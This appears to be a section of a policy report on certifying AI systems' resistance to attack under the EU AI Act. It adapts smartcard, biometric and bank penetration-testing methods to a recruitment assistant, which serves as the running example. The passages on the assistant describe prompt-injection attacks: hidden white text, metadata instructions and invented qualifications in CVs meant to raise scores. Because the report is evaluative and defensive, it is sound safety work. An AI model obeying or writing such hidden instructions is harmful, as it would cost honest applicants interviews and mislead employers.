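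Smartcard evaluators can also use "open samples", special versions of the product on which they can run their own test software without some of the usual protections. They find weak spots faster this way and then confirm the attack on the real product. To keep the rating fair, they score the attack twice and normally use the lower total. One score assumes the attacker has an open sample and adds up to 9 points for how hard it is to obtain, and the other assumes the attacker has none. An AI assessor could likewise search for attacks with the filters off or with access to the model's parameters, and then estimate how difficult the same attack would be for an outsider. This would be more efficient than the procedure in Annex VII of the AI Act, which gives a notified body access to the parameters only as a last resort.

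Some AI products could already benefit from the EUCC. Under Article 42(2) of the AI Act, a system certified under an EU cybersecurity scheme is presumed to meet the Act's cybersecurity requirements, as far as the certificate covers them, if the scheme's reference appears in the Official Journal. But the EUCC certifies products, so an assistant offered only as an online service would probably not qualify. Weekly software changes would also make it hard to follow the scheme's rule that every unit sold must be "strictly identical" to the certified one.

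Two differences limit how well the method applies to language models. An evaluator can check a chip's limited set of commands and connections one by one, but the assistant accepts any text. An attack on a chip also usually either extracts the key or fails, whereas a sentence hidden in a CV may raise its score by three points or thirty, and may work on a fifth of CVs or nearly all of them. An assessor would first have to define what counts as a working attack, for instance raising the score by more than five points on at least one in ten new CVs. The method's points would then measure the effort required for the easiest attack that meets the definition.

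### Counting each kind of fake separately

In biometrics, an attacker may hold up a silicone fingerprint, a mask or a video on a phone. Specialists call this a presentation attack. In the standard ISO/IEC 30107-3, ISO/IEC (2023) set out how to test whether a product detects such fakes. Testers sort the fakes into kinds and calculate an error rate for each:

error rate for one kind = fakes of that kind accepted ÷ fakes of that kind presented

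According to *ISO 30107*, a developer's guide to the standard, the type of attack that succeeds most often determines the overall level of security. Suppose a face recognition system accepts 0 per cent of printed photographs, 1 per cent of videos and 30 per cent of silicone masks. The figure to report is 30 per cent rather than the average of about 10, because an attacker who learns about the weakness will use a silicone mask.

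ISO/IEC give an example in which choosing by average detection rate would favour the wrong product. Testers present ten kinds of fake to two systems. The first detects 90 per cent of the fakes overall but none of the tenth kind, so anyone who discovers that kind can fool it every time. The second detects 85 per cent of each kind. Measured on the kind each system detects least well, the error rate is 100 per cent for the first and 15 per cent for the second.

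The same calculation changes the result for the casino's face recognition system. One miss in 60 attempts with three glasses patterns gives an overall error rate of 1.7 per cent, but the rate for the worst pattern is one in 20, or 5 per cent. Article 15 of the AI Act does not specify which figure the provider should use. A notified body could ask for the worst pattern's rate, and a standard could make that compulsory for every biometric system under the Act.

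The standard covers only attacks at the sensor, according to its summary (IEC, 2023), so it would not deal with someone who poisons the training photographs. Face or fingerprint checks that only confirm a claimed identity, such as unlocking a phone, are not on the Act's high-risk list. For systems on the list, the standard offers a tested way to report results, but following it does not give a presumption of conformity.

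ISO/IEC also warn that error rates for one set of fakes don't apply to another. Varying the material, thickness, moisture and age can produce tens of thousands of kinds of fake fingerprint, and a proper statistical analysis would take hundreds of thousands of attempts. The contents list of a related standard, ISO/IEC 19989-3 (2020), includes minimum test sizes and maximum error rates for evaluating fake detection under Common Criteria. So biometrics specialists have written acceptance criteria even though they can't list every possible fake.

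The maker of the recruitment assistant could adopt this form of reporting at almost no cost. It could give separate results for white text, instructions in a file's metadata, commands in other languages and invented qualifications, and list the worst first. Deciding how finely to divide the attacks is difficult. If the provider groups all hidden text together, the average hides a template that always works. With too many categories, at least one will look bad by chance. For example, if a system lets through 5 per cent of attacks in each of ten categories and testers make 20 attempts per category, at least one category will more likely than not show a rate of 15 per cent or higher. The provider should therefore fix the categories before testing, and the testers should repeat the worst one with fresh examples.

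The 2023 edition also requires a figure that counts errors against honest users. According to ID R&D, which sells fake-detection software, this figure is the share of fakes accepted plus the share of genuine users rejected. A system that accepts 3 per cent of fakes and rejects 2 per cent of genuine users gets 5 per cent. Because rejecting genuine users raises the figure, a maker can't improve it simply by turning nearly everyone away. The assistant's provider should likewise report how many honest applicants its filter flags. It should also report the two rates separately, because missed attacks and false alarms harm different people.

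### Attacking live systems at banks

The Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), the EU's law on IT security in finance, requires certain banks and other financial companies to undergo threat-led penetration testing. In these tests, hired attackers imitate criminals who are thought to be a real danger to the company being tested. According to *DORA*, a page from Austria's financial supervisor, the FMA, the test targets critical systems in live operation. *DORA Resilience Testing Requirements*, a guide from the training company CM-Alliance, contrasts this with an ordinary penetration test, which looks for technical vulnerabilities in a defined set of systems.

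*Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/1190* (European Commission, 2025) sets the detailed rules for threat-led penetration testing (TLPT) under the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA). *DORA Article 26*, on the reference site DORA TLPT, gives the timetable: a test at least every three years, at least 12 weeks of active attacks, and a report from the attackers within four weeks of the end. The bank's defenders don't know about the test while it is running, according to the same site's *Regulation (EU) 2022/2554 · Article 26*. Afterwards both sides go through the attacks together, so the defenders learn what they missed.

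Significant banks must use external testers. Other companies may use their own staff but have to hire outsiders for every third test. A&O Shearman's *EU Delegated Regulation on threat-led penetration testing published in OJ* (2025), a law firm's summary, notes that the rules also cover the independence of internal testers. The bank receives an attestation that the test met the requirements, but there is no pass mark. An attestation is therefore weaker evidence of security than a certificate, although the supervisor sees a summary of the findings and the plans to fix them.

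The most useful part for AI is the preparation, when testers study who is targeting the company and how. The assistant's testers would collect the newest CV templates, read the forums where applicants trade them and write attacks in the same style. Repeating this at fixed intervals would also address a gap in the AI Act, which sets no schedule for how often a provider must look for new attacks.

A live test could harm people who never agreed to it. If testers upload manipulated CVs for a real vacancy and the attack works, a genuine applicant may lose an interview. To avoid this, the employer could create a fictitious vacancy or restore the genuine applicants' ranking before a recruiter reads it. Article 60 of the AI Act allows a provider to test a listed system in real-world conditions before launch, under an approved plan. The people concerned must normally consent, and it must be possible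 to reverse or disregard the system's output.

Bank defenders can also raise the alarm, block an account and trace an intruder, whereas an employer that sees a plausible list of candidates has no sign of an attack to respond to. The bank method would still show whether the assistant's warning about concealed text reaches the recruiter and whether the recruiter acts on it, which a laboratory test of the model can't.

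### Attacker levels and shared attacks for AI

One way to combine these methods is to grade AI systems by the attacker they can withstand. A standard for hiring tools might use three levels:

| Attacker | What the testers get | Possible criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Copier | Published templates, no view of the scores | The worst kind of template changes few scores |
| Persistent user | An employer account and a week to revise attacks | No attack found works on more than a small share of new CVs |
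| Specialist team | A description of the defences, automated attack tools and ten days | The same, with the cost of the cheapest working attack stated |

Evaluators have adapted the Common Criteria factors to new technology before. EURO-MILS's *Addendum to CEM* suggests definitions and values for computer systems that keep programs from interfering with each other. PSA Certified's *Attack Methods* (2022) also uses versions of the five factors. According to Common Criteria, its values are "not mathematically proven" and may need adjusting.

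Attack ratings for AI would need frequent adjustment. Once someone releases an automated attack tool, a layman can carry out an attack that used to take an expert, and the attack's rating drops to the lowest level. The smartcard rules address part of this problem. After a date set by the certification body, evaluators stop awarding points for the original work of developing a known technique.

Assessors would also need a shared collection of attacks, so that notified bodies start from the same list. Tamponi and colleagues propose a repository of test methods as part of their layered standards. In the smartcard field, evaluators must consider at least the attacks in ENISA's document. Experts from industry, laboratories and certification bodies compiled the document and update it as necessary. It only outlines the attacks, and the certification bodies hold the details. The document also encourages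 laboratories to look for attacks it doesn't list.

A collection of attacks on language models would go out of date faster, and testing with it could reveal the attacks to a model's developer. If the assistant runs on a rented model, every test CV passes through the developer's service, and the developer could train the next version on those attacks. Assessors would need contracts that forbid this, some attacks that they use only once, and people who keep writing replacements. The collection should also include attacks that broke the most resistant models, since those worked on other models much more often than attacks that broke other models worked on the most resistant ones.

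### Test facilities, sandboxes and safety cases

Article 57 of the AI Act requires member states to set up regulatory sandboxes, in which a company can develop and test a system under an authority's supervision before launch. At the end, the company gets a report that market surveillance authorities and notified bodies must take into account favourably. A sandbox could give a small provider access to specialists it couldn't afford to hire. But participation is voluntary, places are limited, and Article 57 doesn't require an adversarial test. A favourable report on data protection and documentation would do little for an applicant whose competitor hides text in an application.

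Article 84 provides for EU testing support structures, which help authorities with technical advice and testing. These structures could maintain the attack collection and check whether different assessors reach similar results on the same system. They would need permanent staff to update the tests, because a facility that runs the same tests every year would fall behind the attackers.

A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use, with evidence for each step. Operators in fields such as nuclear power and rail have long used safety cases. For the assistant, the main claim might be that hidden text will rarely keep an honest applicant from getting an interview. The provider would split this into smaller claims about the filter, the model and the recruiter, and attach test results to each.

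Writing the argument out can expose an assumption that is not visible in a list of test scores, such as that two defences fail independently. Suppose the filter misses 10 per cent of attacks and the model obeys 5 per cent. If the failures are independent, 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.5 per cent of attacks get through both. If every attack that fools the model also gets past the filter, the figure is 5 per cent. An attacker will look for attacks that defeat both, so the provider would have to test the defences together before claiming the lower figure.

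Safety cases are risky because the provider that writes them also wants to believe them. A long, orderly document can persuade a reader who has never tried to break the system, and internal control doesn't require an outside reader. A safety case for resistance to attack would be more credible if an independent tester had to choose its weakest claim and spend a fixed amount of time trying to disprove it.

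### Costs and objections

Skilled people's time is the main expense. ENISA's document gives about three person-months as a guide for testing a new chip from scratch at the highest level, and one to three for a product built on a certified chip. At an assumed rate of €1,200 per day, these are rough costs for a recruitment-software company with €4 million in turnover:

| Amount of testing | Working days | Cost | Share of turnover |
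|---|---|---|---|
| Three specialists for ten days | 30 | €36,000 | 0.9% |
| Three person-months, as for a new chip | about 63 | about €76,000 | 1.9% |
| Four testers for 12 weeks, as a bank might hire | 240 | €288,000 | 7.2% |

The last option would cost more than twice the €120,000 maximum fine that such a company faces for failing the essential requirements. It would make sense for a system that ranks millions of applicants, but hardly for a small firm with a few dozen customers. iTeh Standards' *Fixed-time cybersecurity evaluation methodology for ICT products* (2022) describes a cheaper approach, the European standard EN 17640, which estimates the effort for each task so that an evaluation fits into a fixed time. The time limit protects small companies from high costs, but attackers who know the limit also know how long they would have to work to exceed the testers' effort.

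Besides the price, industry objects to the compliance burden and the risk that suppliers will withdraw components, both of which Schnurr's industry-supported papers raise. Companies also fear for their trade secrets when assessors examine their models. These objections are strongest against a single demanding test for everyone and weaker against graded levels, since a provider could share the cost of testing a common model with its competitors and pay separately only for its own product.

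Civil society groups worry more about who controls the tests. Corporate Europe Observatory has complained that standards are written in private, and the same complaint would apply to a confidential collection of attacks run by industry experts and laboratories. The Future of Life Institute has requested stronger protection for informants, which would also help outside testers who find attacks missing from the official collection.

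Assessors have good reason to keep a working attack secret until it is fixed, but they don't need to keep the rest of the assessment secret. Since the 2025 amendment, ENISA has had to publish each EUCC product's security target, which sets out the claims the evaluators checked, alongside the certification report. An AI assessor could similarly publish the level of attacker it tested against, the testers' time and access, and the worst result for each kind of attack, while withholding the exact wording that worked.
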